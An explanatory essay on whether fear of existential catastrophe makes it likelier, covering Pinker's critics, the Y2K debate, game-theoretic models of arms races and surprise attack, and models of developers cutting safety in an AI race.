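# Does Fear of Existential Catastrophe Make Catastrophe More Likely?

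## The claim that fear of catastrophe can bring it closer

An existential catastrophe is an event that kills all of humanity or permanently destroys most of its future prospects. The candidates researchers discuss most are nuclear war, engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence (AI) that escapes human control. A small academic field, existential risk studies, examines how such events could happen and how to prevent them. Its researchers generally assume that warning of a catastrophe makes it less likely. Some critics think a warning can instead help cause the catastrophe by frightening governments, companies and believers into doing dangerous things.

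Steven Pinker (2018), a psychologist at Harvard University, argues in the book *Enlightenment Now* and in a newspaper essay based on it that "false alarms to catastrophic risks can themselves be catastrophic." He thinks that pondering terrible risks can lead to worse than a few needless precautions, and he gives three examples. Fear of a "missile gap", a nonexistent Soviet lead in missiles, set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s. The United States justified its 2003 invasion of Iraq by the possibility that Saddam Hussein was developing nuclear weapons. And the great powers refuse to promise not to use nuclear weapons first, partly because they want to keep that option against other supposed existential threats, such as bioterrorism and cyberattacks.

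Pinker also worries that, because people have limited money, brainpower and anxiety, listing exotic dangers beside climate change and nuclear war will make those two seem less urgent. His greater worry is that people who think humanity is doomed anyway will become resigned and see little reason to give up fossil fuels or press a government about its nuclear weapons. He cites a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries, in which most of the respondents who thought their way of life would probably end within a century agreed that the grim outlook meant looking after themselves and those they love.

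Pinker does worry about some threats. In the same essay, he calls climate change and nuclear war real and unsolved, and notes with approval that the world has cut its nuclear arsenals by 85 per cent. In a letter published in *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), on the blog Why Evolution Is True, he added economic stagnation and authoritarian populism to the threats that trouble him, and dismissed the existential threat from AI as "completely hypothetical".

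### From fear to catastrophe, link by link

Pinker's sentence about false alarms combines the claim that a false alarm can do great harm with the claim that fear of an event can make that event more likely. The Iraq war supports only the first claim, since the invasion was not the nuclear attack on the United States that its advocates said they feared. The same is true of a more recent version of the argument, in the magazine New Humanist, where the worry is that fear of AI will lead democracies to use emergency powers and suspend freedoms. That would be a grave loss, but not the extinction people feared. The arms race of the 1960s better supports the second claim, but only if larger arsenals made nuclear war more likely, which believers in deterrence deny.

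For fear to bring on the thing feared, three things have to happen in turn:

1. People come to fear a catastrophe.
2. The fear changes what they do. They may race, which means speeding up development and accepting more danger to get ahead of a rival or keep up with one. They may strike first, or take up extreme commitments that seem to license any means.
3. What they do raises the chance of the feared outcome above what it would have been without the fear.

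The claim is hard to assess mainly because it requires a comparison with what would have happened without the fear. A frightened state that built missiles might have built them anyway, for prestige or to please its air force, so the many stories of frightened people behaving dangerously don't by themselves show that fear raised the risk. Fear also prompts precautions, and any estimate of its overall effect has to include them.

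Whether a warning raises the risk of catastrophe on average depends on how often it leads to safeguards or to a race, and how much each changes the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that a technology carries a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe if nobody worries about it, and that a warning is equally likely to produce safeguards that cut the chance to 5 per cent or a race that raises it to 15. The warning then makes no difference on average, because the average of 5 and 15 is 10. If the race would instead raise the chance to 30 per cent, the average becomes 17.5, and the warning does harm overall even though it works half the time. In both cases, someone who studied only the races would think warnings disastrous, while studying only the safeguards would make them seem harmless.

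Resignation increases the risk in a different way, because people who have given up fail to take precautions rather than racing or striking first. Evidence that a sense of doom makes citizens passive is therefore not evidence that it makes governments reckless, so Pinker's survey figure cannot support his remarks about the arms race.

### Fear of the rival and fear of the technology

"Fear of catastrophe" covers two fears that can push behaviour in opposite directions. Fear of the rival is the fear that an opponent will attack first or be the first to gain a decisive weapon or technology. Fear of the technology is the fear that the weapon, war or AI system will destroy everyone, whoever builds or starts it. A government that believes its enemy is ahead in missiles has a reason to build missiles faster, but it also has a reason to negotiate if it believes that any nuclear war would kill its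 own population as well as the enemy's.

Pinker's examples are all fears of an enemy: Soviet missiles, an Iraqi bomb, a biological or cyber attack. But he mainly criticizes people like the astrophysicist Martin Rees, whose 2003 book *Our Final Hour* includes the possibility that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. Such an accident would also kill the people running the collider, and fear of it gives no one a reason to build a bigger collider before a rival does. So the missile gap has little bearing on the effects of warnings like Rees's, unless fear of a technology tends to turn into fear of whoever else might get it.

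Fear of catastrophe sometimes brings it closer. A person who thinks that superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, could decide the fate of the world has reason to care who builds it. New Humanist describes AI company leaders who seem to trust their own future superintelligence to save humanity and expect a rival's to destroy it. How often fear of superintelligence turns into fear of a rival's superintelligence, and in whom, matters more to Pinker's argument than anything in his list of false alarms.

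In September 1924, Winston Churchill published "Shall We All Commit Suicide?", an essay on the prospect that new weapons would wipe out humanity. Many intellectuals of the decade shared his gloom. In *The 100-Year Extinction Panic Is Back, Right on Schedule*, Harper (2024), who studies the history of such fears, asks whether these intellectuals' belief that humans are too vicious to avoid war was partly self-fulfilling. Harper does not trace any decision for war back to their pessimism. As a counterexample, Harper notes that less than a year after Churchill's essay, governments signed the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war.

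### The replies of Torres and Häggström

Phil Torres, a scholar of existential risk who now writes as Émile P. Torres, wrote the most detailed reply to Pinker. *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"* (Torres, 2018) goes through the argument paragraph by paragraph. On Iraq, Torres objects that the Bush administration's claims were political and that some rested on cherry-picked intelligence, so we can learn little from them about the effect of sober warnings from scientists. Torres also asks why Pinker passes over alarms that were justified. Some people in the 1930s thought those who warned about Nazi Germany were hysterical, but the warnings were right, and concern about the ozone layer led to the Montreal Protocol of 1987.

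These counterexamples have the same weakness as Pinker's examples, because each side picked the cases that suit it. The German example also complicates both sides' arguments, because it involved fear of a rival, the kind that drives arms races, and the fear was correct. If governments had acted on it earlier, they would have rearmed or fought sooner, and Torres thinks that heeding it might have prevented the Second World War.

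Torres's argument about psychology is stronger. Pinker borrows from the journalist Gregg Easterbrook the idea that "collapse anxiety", the fear that civilisation may implode and that nobody can stop it, makes Americans unhappy despite their rising fortunes. Torres could find no data to support this, and suggests that worry might equally push people to vote, donate or take up research, as it did in Torres's own case. The 2013 survey is some evidence, but it shows only that two opinions are correlated. People who already preferred to look after their own may find it easier to believe in a grim future.

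Pinker's critics also dispute whether anyone preaches doom at all. As an example of resignation, Pinker quotes a line from the *New York Times*, that the facts "should lead any reasonable person to conclude that humanity is screwed". Torres traced it to a review of a book about nuclear weapons, whose author meant that somebody would probably use such a weapon again. Rees put civilisation's odds of surviving the century at no better than even unless it changes course, which Torres likens to a doctor telling a patient to change habits or face a 50 per cent chance of dying. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström likewise argues in *Some notes on Pinker's response to Phil Torres* (2019) that researchers nearly always say that there are risks and that we should find ways to avoid them. That is fair to the researchers, but it does not settle what the public hears, because a frightened teenager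 can take a measured estimate to mean certain death. Torres insists elsewhere in the critique on distinguishing specialists from the public.

Häggström had already debated Pinker at the European Parliament in October 2017, where Pinker argued that one more global threat might overwhelm people worried about nuclear war and climate change. Häggström (2017), in *The AI meeting in Brussels last week*, replied that our response should depend on whether the danger from AI is real. If it is spurious, that alone is reason to drop the subject, and the point about overwhelmed citizens adds nothing. If it is real, Pinker is advising silence about something that may kill everyone. If we do not know, the sensible course is to discuss it openly and find out.

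The same distinction weakens Pinker's list of false alarms, because the harm done by false alarms does not show that true alarms do harm. But Häggström's argument also has a gap, because it assumes that talking about a real danger helps. A true alarm would do harm if it set off a race to build the dangerous thing, and this is the case that should trouble people who issue warnings. Showing that the danger is real does not address this concern, which can only be answered with evidence about how people respond to such warnings.

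### The Year 2000 bug

Pinker's favourite example of a false alarm is the Year 2000 bug. Early programmers stored years as two digits to save memory, so many programs would read "00" as 1900 when 2000 began. Experts predicted failures in banks, lifts, power stations and missile silos. Organisations spent enormous sums on repairs, and then almost nothing happened. Pinker compares the repairers who took credit to a man who sells elephant repellent and cites the absence of elephants as proof that it works.

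One would expect a quiet New Year whether the danger had been imaginary or real but averted by repairs, so the quiet alone does not show which was the case. The same problem arises whenever a warning helps prevent a catastrophe.

The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, which had overseen the US preparations, judged in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) that the effort was justified and that the money spent, about $100 billion in the United States alone, was necessary. (Pinker gives that figure for the whole world; The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* puts the total near $300 billion.) The committee listed failures that were all minor or quickly fixed, including late Medicare payments, trouble on emergency telephone lines and a degraded spy satellite. A contributor to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, thought that serious disruption could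 have followed if media hype had not spurred so much repair work in the final six months.

Further evidence comes from places that did not prepare, which the Australian economist Quiggin examines in *The Y2K scare* (2005). Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and a British task force advised travellers to stay away from the country over the New Year. Italy had hardly any trouble, and the same was true of the many small firms and schools that had done nothing. Quiggin adds that the evidence was available beforehand. One consultancy expected 35 per cent of failures to occur during 1999, as organisations entered their 2000 financial year, which implied about twice as many in 2000. No critical system failed in 1999, so by that ratio none should have been expected to fail in 2000.

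The committee members admitted that the calm abroad was "somewhat surprising". They suggested that the slower countries had done more in the last two months than anyone noticed, and had learned from the countries that went first. Quiggin finds this hard to reconcile with the original warning. If the danger lay in vast numbers of devices that each needed checking, Italy could not have relied on another country's checks. If learning from other countries was enough, Australia should have done the same and saved its money.

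Quiggin has the stronger argument about most of the spending. The committee's own figures support him, since forecasters had expected 2 to 3 per cent of embedded chips to fail and tests in late 1999 pointed to 0.001 per cent. But comparing Italy with America cannot show what would have happened if nobody anywhere had repaired anything, and Quiggin accepts that the work prevented some minor problems and that a few critical systems needed fixing in advance. In his retrospective, *Y2K: Apocalypse averted or pointless panic?*, he observes that hardly any serious peer-reviewed research assessed how bad the problem was. The people in charge also had little reason to ask, because a manager who argued for waiting would be blamed for any failure, while one who ordered full repairs could credit them if little went wrong.

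Y2K is a poor example of a self-fulfilling fear, because reprogramming a computer does not make it more likely to crash. The closest it came was in the economy, where stockpiling or a flight from American markets might have caused a downturn even if every computer had worked. The Senate committee credited Alan Greenspan, then head of the US central bank, with preventing both. By reassuring people, he may have reduced the danger their fear posed, but the committee did not estimate what would have happened without him.

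### What different kinds of evidence can show about a cause

Nobody has observed an existential catastrophe, so nobody can count how many were caused by fear. Pinker objects to estimating the probability of doom because we "cannot replay history thousands of times and count the outcomes", but this difficulty applies equally to his own claim that alarm raises the risk. All the evidence concerns smaller disasters, near misses, or steps that people believe lead towards a catastrophe.

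In a formal model, a theorist specifies what each side wants and knows, then works out what it will do. Theorists can use these models to prove that fear is enough to produce a race or a first strike under stated assumptions, and to find conditions under which the same fear produces caution. The models can't establish whether those assumptions describe any real government. Laboratory games come closer to proving cause, because the experimenter randomly assigns the danger each player faces, so any difference in behaviour between the groups must come from the danger or from chance. But the players are usually strangers playing for small sums, with no generals or voters to answer to.

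Surveys reach more people but provide weaker evidence about causes. If people who expect the end of the world also favour drastic measures, the expectation may have caused the preference, or something else, such as distrust of government, may have caused both. An experiment within a survey, in which only some respondents read a frightening text, removes that doubt, but only for what people say that day.

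Counts of wars reflect real decisions, but the fear behind those decisions was not randomly assigned. States are most afraid when they are in most danger, so a link between fear and war could mean that fear causes war, or only that frightened leaders had read the situation correctly. Minutes and private letters in archives can show what leaders believed and whether they had other motives. But even a perfect archive records only what happened, and what a less frightened government would have done remains a matter of judgement.

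The record is thinner for today's AI companies and governments because most of their private papers have not been released. A founder who says that fear of a rival made the company necessary may be sincere but also has investors to persuade. Violence by people who expected a catastrophe is often well documented, but reporters seldom write about the far larger number who held the same belief and did not become violent. Without a rough count of that larger group, no one can say how much the belief adds to the risk of violence.

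## Models of arming and striking first out of fear

Two governments that both want peace can still end up in an arms race. The political scientist John Herz named this problem the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Where groups live side by side with no authority above them, each has to worry that another will attack or dominate it, so it gathers power to protect itself. That makes the others less safe, and they gather more power too, even if no group is greedy.

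States can rarely protect themselves as harmlessly as a householder who puts bars on the windows. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) illustrates this with the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a strong fleet to keep its shipping lanes open. Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. He was right, but the Germans knew that in any quarrel the same British fleet could seize their colonies and trade.

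Governments that do not understand the dilemma make it worse. In 1949 Dean Acheson, the US secretary of state, assured senators that only a country planning aggression had reason to fear the NATO treaty. A government that reasons this way will take any objection to its weapons as proof of hostile intent and arm further.

### Threats that provoke and weakness that invites attack

In a 1976 book, Jervis contrasted two explanations of war, which scholars now call the spiral model and the deterrence model. According to a course handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, in both models war results when governments wrongly expect a policy to make the other side comply. In the spiral model, they make threats, which frighten an opponent who only wanted to be safe into arming or lashing out. In the deterrence model, they make concessions, which an aggressor takes as a sign of weakness and follows with more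 demands.

Jervis thinks that governments have made both mistakes. France may have helped to set off a spiral in the 1920s by demanding too much security against Germany. Britain then treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances, partly because of what the British believed had caused the First World War. That would have been a good policy towards a Germany content with its borders. *War and Misperception* (Jervis 1988) makes the general point that both overestimates and underestimates of hostility have led to war. Fear of a rival therefore adds to the danger when the rival is arming out of fear, and reduces it when the rival is looking for a weak victim. A government seldom knows which kind of rival it faces, and Jervis doubts that historians can always tell, even with full access to the archives.

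Correcting a misperception would end a spiral but may not end a security dilemma. Another handout from MIT OpenCourseWare distinguishes conflicts fuelled by misperception from tragic ones that arise from competition for security. Two governments may both arm even though each knows that the other prefers peace, because neither can be sure that the other trusts it.

### How much suspicion it takes

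Jervis begins with Rousseau's story of a stag hunt. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag and eat well. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter wants the stag most, but one who doubts his companions will go after the rabbit.

Suppose two governments must each choose whether to arm or restrain themselves, without seeing what the other chooses. Each values mutual restraint at 4, arming alone at 3, mutual arming at 2 and restraining alone at 0. Let *p* be the probability that the rival restrains. Restraint is then worth 4*p* on average, and arming is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is at least as good when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, or *p* ≥ 2/3. A government that likes mutual restraint best will therefore still arm if it thinks the chance of its rival arming is more than one in three.

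Now suppose that restraining alone means conquest or annihilation, valued at −100. Restraint is then worth 4*p* − 100(1 − *p*), and it matches arming only when *p* reaches 102/103, or about 99 per cent. If the government sees even a 1 per cent chance that its rival will arm, arming is worth 2.99 and restraint 2.96, so it arms, although it is no more aggressive than before and still prefers peace.

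In the final case, mutual arming is also worth −100, as if it led to a war that destroyed both sides. If the rival arms, a government loses 100 whatever it does. If the rival restrains, restraint brings 4 and arming brings 3. Restraint is therefore never worse than arming, however suspicious the government is.

| Value to one government | Ordinary rivalry | Restraining alone is ruinous | Mutual arming is ruinous too |
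|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| It arms alone | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both arm | 2 | 2 | −100 |
| It restrains alone | 0 | −100 | −100 |
| Restrains if it thinks the rival will, with probability of at least | 67% | 99% | any |

Assigning −100 to restraining alone represents fear of the rival and pushes the government towards arming. Assigning the same −100 to mutual arming as well adds fear of the technology or the war, and pushes the government towards restraint.

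Jervis likewise argues that the strongest driver of the security dilemma is what a state stands to lose if it shows restraint and the other side does not. He cites the American debate over rushing to build the hydrogen bomb, or "super". Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States could survive a temporary Soviet lead, which puts them in the first column of the table. Its advocates belong in the second: "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain."

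A shared dread of war can be exploited when each side would most like to be the only one armed. If the value of arming alone rises from 3 to 5, mutual arming stays at −100 and restraining alone returns to 0, a government arms only if it is more than 99 per cent sure that its rival will restrain. Suspicion therefore makes it more cautious. But if a government convinces its rival that it will arm regardless, the rival will restrain, leaving that government the only one armed. Game theorists call this game Chicken, and Jervis notes that it rewards commitment and feigned irrationality, which are risky if both sides try them.

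*The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) finds a similar division in a bargaining game. When conflict would do little harm and moving first brings a large advantage, aggression by one side encourages aggression by the other. Otherwise, it makes the other side hold back. In the same game, making conflict more harmful does not always make it less likely.

### Schelling's burglar

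Arming leaves time for second thoughts, but a surprise attack may not. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), written by the economist Thomas Schelling for the RAND Corporation, an American defence research institute, and reprinted in his *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), describes a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder thinks the burglar is about to shoot, and so on. Each further guess seems to add a reason to fire first.

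Schelling found in his first model that suspicion does not feed on itself between two players who calculate correctly, though many people remember the story as proof that it does.

In his main example, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. Each side also has some probability of attacking when it should not, through irrationality, accident or a hidden preference for war, and both sides know these probabilities. If the rival's probability is 20 per cent, waiting is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.7, and attacking is worth 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4, so it is better to wait. Attacking becomes the better choice only when the probability exceeds 50 per cent.

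If each side's probability of attacking irrationally is below 50 per cent, neither chooses to attack. Each can work this out about the other, so fear adds nothing to the original risk of an irrational attack. If either side's probability is above 50 per cent, the other attacks in self-defence. The first side expects this and attacks at the same time, so war is certain.

Schelling found the compounding fear he was looking for when he changed his assumption about how people react. Suppose the householder shoots out of nervousness and is more likely to fire the more frightened he is. The burglar sees that he is nervous and becomes nervous too, which frightens the householder more. A committee can behave similarly without anyone panicking if its members need different amounts of provocation to vote for war and chance affects who attends.

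Warning systems can produce the same effect between calm and rational governments. A commander who demands less evidence before retaliating is less likely to miss a real attack but more likely to launch on a false alarm. If one side makes its system more sensitive, it becomes more likely to attack by mistake, which gives the other side reason to do the same. Depending on the numbers, the adjustments either taper off or keep growing.

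Schelling calculated that if two sides are equally likely to attack deliberately, both would do best to agree to have no warning systems. He doubted that anyone could enforce an agreement on how sensitive warning systems should be, because sensitivity depends on how long people will wait for confirmation in a future emergency. A government might do better to pay to improve its rival's warning system, or to visibly give up some of its own ability to attack by surprise. Schelling compared this to two distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on their shared vault, where if one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

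Jervis's analysis also qualifies the last column of the table, where striking first gives no protection. He thought the old kinds of misjudgement were much less likely to start a nuclear war because leaders knew how destructive it would be. But he worried that in a deep crisis they might come to see war as inevitable, and striking first as the only way to limit the damage.

Suppose a government values peace at 4, striking a waiting rival at −60 because the rival retaliates, a simultaneous strike at −80, and waiting while the rival strikes at −100. All three kinds of war are terrible, and the government will strike only if it thinks the chance of an enemy attack is above about 76 per cent. Dread of nuclear war restrains a government that thinks war is possible, but once the government is nearly certain that war is coming, a pre-emptive attack looks like the lesser disaster. Laboratory games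 can test whether people are as patient as this calculation implies.

### How a small chance of an aggressor can make everyone arm

Schelling's calculating players all want the same things to the same degree. Baliga and Sjöström (2004) prove in *Arms Races and Negotiations* that suspicion can build on itself through calculation alone if governments differ in ways their rivals cannot see.

In the model, two governments decide at the same moment whether to build new weapons. If neither builds, each gets 0. A government that does not build while its rival does loses an amount *d*. A government that builds incurs a cost *c*, and receives a small benefit μ if its rival does not build. Besides money, the cost includes a leader's scruples and whatever else the country could do with the funds, less any prestige or political advantage from the weapons. Each government knows its own cost but only how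 likely each possible value of its rival's cost is. Every possible cost is smaller than *d*, so either government would rather build than be unarmed against an armed rival.

A government whose cost of building weapons is below μ will build them no matter what its rival does. Baliga and Sjöström assume that such governments are very rare, so there is a high probability that both governments prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome.

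Suppose *d* is 12, μ is 0.1, and costs are spread evenly between 0 and 10. Committed aggressors are then 1 per cent of all possible governments. Any other government faces at least a 1 per cent chance that its rival will build, which makes building worth 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 12, or about 0.22. The 2.2 per cent of governments with costs below 0.22 will therefore build. But a 2.2 per cent chance of an armed rival makes building worth 0.36, so the share rises to 3.6 per cent, and then to 5.3. By the eighteenth step it includes every government, even one for which arming costs 10. Each government reasons through all these steps before any of them has built anything.

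The chain reaches every government whenever the distribution of costs meets what Baliga and Sjöström call the multiplier condition, *F*(*c*)*d* ≥ *c* for every possible cost *c*, where *F*(*c*) is the share of governments with costs of *c* or less. In the example, *F*(*c*) is *c*/10, so *F*(*c*)*d* is 1.2*c* and the condition holds. Every government is then certain to arm if there is any chance, however small, of a committed aggressor.

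Suspicion spreads when some government is always close to changing its mind, but the chain can break if none is. If 1 per cent of governments were committed aggressors and nearly all the rest had costs above 5, the first step would still make building worth only 0.22, and hardly any others would build. Baliga and Sjöström point out that an earlier model by Andrew Kydd has no such chain because it has just two types of state, "greedy" and "security-seeking".

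A catastrophic *d* makes the chain much harder to break. If *d* were 1,000, a 1 per cent chance of an armed rival would by itself make building worth about 10.1, and every government would arm at the first step even if most had high costs. As in the second column of the table, a very small suspicion is enough to make a government arm if losing to a rival is bad enough.

### What talk can change

Baliga and Sjöström show that if governments can talk before choosing whether to arm, the probability of an arms race can fall from 1 to almost 0, provided committed aggressors are rare enough. This result is not obvious, because no court enforces arms treaties and every government wants its rival to restrain itself, so one would expect them all to claim to be peaceful.

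In their solution, each government announces that it is either a dove or a hawk. The great majority, for which arming is costly, truthfully say "dove". The toughest governments, including the committed aggressors, also say "dove", to catch their rivals unarmed. Those in between say "hawk". They are fairly tough but would hold back if they were sure their rival would too.

If both governments say "hawk", each learns that the other is not a committed aggressor, and neither builds weapons. If one says "hawk" and the other "dove", both build. If both say "dove", the peaceful governments hold back and the toughest build. The fairly tough governments call themselves hawks, accepting more arms races in return for knowing exactly what their rival will do, because they care most about making the same choice as the rival. This leaves only the toughest and the peaceful among the doves, so suspicion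 can no longer spread from one to the other through the governments in between.

Baliga and Sjöström prove that in any solution where talk prevents some arms races, peaceful governments sometimes trust an aggressor, because an aggressor would never identify itself. Their example is the naval agreement of 1935, in which Hitler accepted a fleet 35 per cent the size of Britain's without intending to keep to the limit.

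The result shows only that talk can work. The same model also has a solution in which both sides ignore everything they hear and arm, and another in which talk produces peace only about half the time. Talk is also useless if the advantage of striking first is so large that each side would attack even a peaceful rival, and it cannot fix a warning system that gives false alarms.

### What the models leave out

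The 2004 model ends when the governments have chosen their weapons, so it cannot settle the dispute with believers in deterrence over whether an arms race makes war more likely. Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge that they simply assume mutual distrust is the problem.

These models also treat each country as one person with clear preferences. But factions within a country disagree, and some may want the other side to be afraid. Baliga and Sjöström suggest that extremists might riot to alarm a foreign leader into arming, because the resulting escalation would suit them.

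Real governments also choose more than once. Jervis thinks wars between satisfied states would be much more common if international politics were not mostly a series of small transactions, in which each side can see whether the other has kept its word before risking more. Inspections also help each side check this. States may also be able to buy weapons that protect them without threatening anyone, and where defence is easier than attack, a frightened state can prepare its defences and wait. In 1914 the armies of Europe rushed to attack because they believed that whoever moved first would win, while the navies prepared to defend themselves because they knew that mines, submarines and coastal guns favoured the defender.

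The players in the arming game also cannot bargain to share what they are competing for. Baliga and Sjöström (2013), in *Bargaining and War*, ask why rational governments would fight a costly war when they could negotiate a settlement that left both better off. Governments would always settle if they knew everything relevant about each other and could compensate each other freely, but often neither condition holds.

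These models don't explain where their payoffs come from, and this is their most important omission for understanding the effect of warnings. A theorist can just assign an outcome a value of −100, but a real government forms its view from intelligence reports, lobbying and argument. All these models also assume that weapons do harm only when a rival has them or uses them. A technology that might accidentally destroy everyone, including the country that built it, needs a model in which haste itself is dangerous.

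## Models of races to build a dangerous technology

A laboratory that hurries to finish a new virus or AI system before its rival may cause an accident that kills people on both sides. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of such a race. The model was meant for AI but fits any technology where finishing first brings a large advantage and precautions take time.

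Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ. Each team then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (no danger). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the technology first. The technology works with probability *s*, the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Skimping on safety seldom changes who wins when μ is large, because the teams differ so much in capability, but even a little skimping can decide the race when μ is small.

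A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much worse the team considers a rival's success than its own. Enmity ranges from 0, when the team doesn't care who wins, to 1, when it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

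### How far teams cut safety

The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. The equilibrium is easiest to find when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself.

If a team then cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Each extra win is worth *s* × *e*, where *s* is the chance that the technology works and *e* is how much the team prefers its own success. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of races it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, so teams settle on *s* = μ/(*en*), or on full safety if that number is above 1.

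With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 1, the teams settle on a safety level of 0.5 and half of all races end in disaster. With five teams, 80 per cent do. If enmity between the two teams falls to 0.5, they take full precautions and the risk disappears. All the teams already understand the danger perfectly, so warning them again would change nothing, even though they would all be better off if everyone took full care.

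Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

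Ignorance is safest because a team that doesn't know its own capability might already be well ahead, so it has less reason to take risks. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak. When every team knows every team's capability, the leader takes risks if the runner-up is close behind, and sets its safety just low enough that overtaking isn't worth the extra danger to the runner-up. Which of the last two cases is more dangerous depends on enmity and on μ, as the first and third rows show.

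Extra teams usually add to the danger, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability. A reckless winner must then be a weak team that happened to face even weaker ones, which becomes less likely as more teams join. With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 5, the risk is 3 per cent with two teams and about 1.3 per cent with five.

Lower enmity reduces the risk in all three situations, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. Warnings can also affect enmity. Since the scale runs from 0 for a disaster to 1 for winning, *e* is the harm of losing, compared with winning, as a fraction of the harm of a disaster. Suppose a team values winning at 100, losing at 50 and a disaster at 0, which makes its enmity 0.5. If a warning persuades it that a disaster would be worth −400, the harm of losing is 50 out of 500, and enmity falls to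 0.1. But if the warning persuades it that the winner will rule the world, so that losing would be as bad as a disaster, enmity rises to 1. A warning about superintelligence may well make teams fear both the technology, which slows this race, and their rivals, which speeds it up.

### When "better us than them" is true

It doesn't follow that a group should hurry to build a dangerous technology just because the technology would be safer in its hands than in a rival's. People who favour racing often give this reason.

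In an example with invented figures, two careful developers each have a 50 per cent chance of winning the race, and the winner has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The total risk is therefore 10 per cent. If one developer rushes while the other stays careful, it wins 80 per cent of the time, but its chance of causing a disaster when it wins rises to 30 per cent. The total risk is then 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 10, or 26 per cent. Rushing makes a disaster much more likely, even though the rival wins less often.

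Suppose that the rival is reckless and has a probability *r* of causing a disaster if it wins. Being careful gives a total risk of 0.05 + 0.5*r*, and rushing gives 0.24 + 0.2*r*. A developer who cares only about avoiding disaster should rush only if *r* is above about 63 per cent. This is more than twice the developer's own risk when rushing, because rushing also adds risk in the races that the developer would have won by being careful. In 100 races, rushing wins 30 that the rival would have won, and causes 9 disasters in them. It also causes 10 extra disasters in the 50 races that the developer would have won anyway. To make up for these 19 disasters, rushing would have to prevent at least 19 that the rival would have caused by winning the other 30 races.

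Rushing is worthwhile at a lower value of *r* if the rival is fast as well as reckless. If the rival wins 80 per cent of races against a careful developer and half against a rushing one, the developer should rush when *r* is above about 43 per cent. The threshold is lower because rushing adds risk to races the developer would have won by being careful, and there are now fewer of those. The threshold also falls if rushing adds little risk. In the original example, if rushing raised the developer's own risk only from 10 to 12 per cent, it would be worthwhile whenever *r* was above about 15 per cent.

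"Better us than them" can therefore be a good reason to hurry, but only if the developer has judged its rival correctly. If two careful developers each wrongly believe that the other's risk is above 63 per cent, both rush. Each still wins half the time, but the total risk rises from 10 per cent to 30. Each has also made the other more dangerous. Even while the other rushes, a developer that cared only about safety would do better to slow down, which would lower the total risk to 26 per cent.

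Few developers care only about safety. With the values from *Racing to the Precipice*, a developer does better by rushing against a careful rival if its enmity is above about 0.59, and against a rushing rival if its enmity is above about 0.19. Developers with enmity between those two thresholds are in Rousseau's stag hunt, where each will be careful only if it trusts the other to be careful. Above 0.59, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, where both rush whatever they believe about each other and end up worse off than if both had been careful.

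### Luck, laggards and safety research that backfires

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the highest score always wins, but real research depends partly on luck. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) therefore adds a measure called decisiveness. When it is zero, each side has an even chance however well it performs, and when it is very high, the slightest lead guarantees victory. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because skimping on safety is more likely to change who wins.

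The advice about secrecy changes too. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that open knowledge of everyone's capabilities is riskier than secrecy only when decisiveness is high. In less decisive races openness is safer, because competitors who are hopelessly behind can see that they have no reason to gamble. Their examples include the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957, which revealed a close rival and led President Eisenhower to speed up the American satellite programme, and South Africa's secret nuclear weapons, which set off no race. They chose these examples to illustrate the model, so the examples can't test it. After Sputnik, the American government also hurried without taking a risk that could have killed everyone.

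Fear can also do harm by making a race seem more decisive than it is. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress could make states cut corners for an advantage that doesn't exist. But they assume in their equations that both sides know how decisive the race is, so they have not modelled this mistake.

They also consider states that would mind a disaster less than others would, which they think is more likely to be true of autocracies. Such a state takes fewer precautions, and a more cautious rival responds by taking fewer too. The race becomes even more dangerous if the loser's experiments can also cause a disaster, because neither side then gets the full benefit of its own precautions, so each takes fewer.

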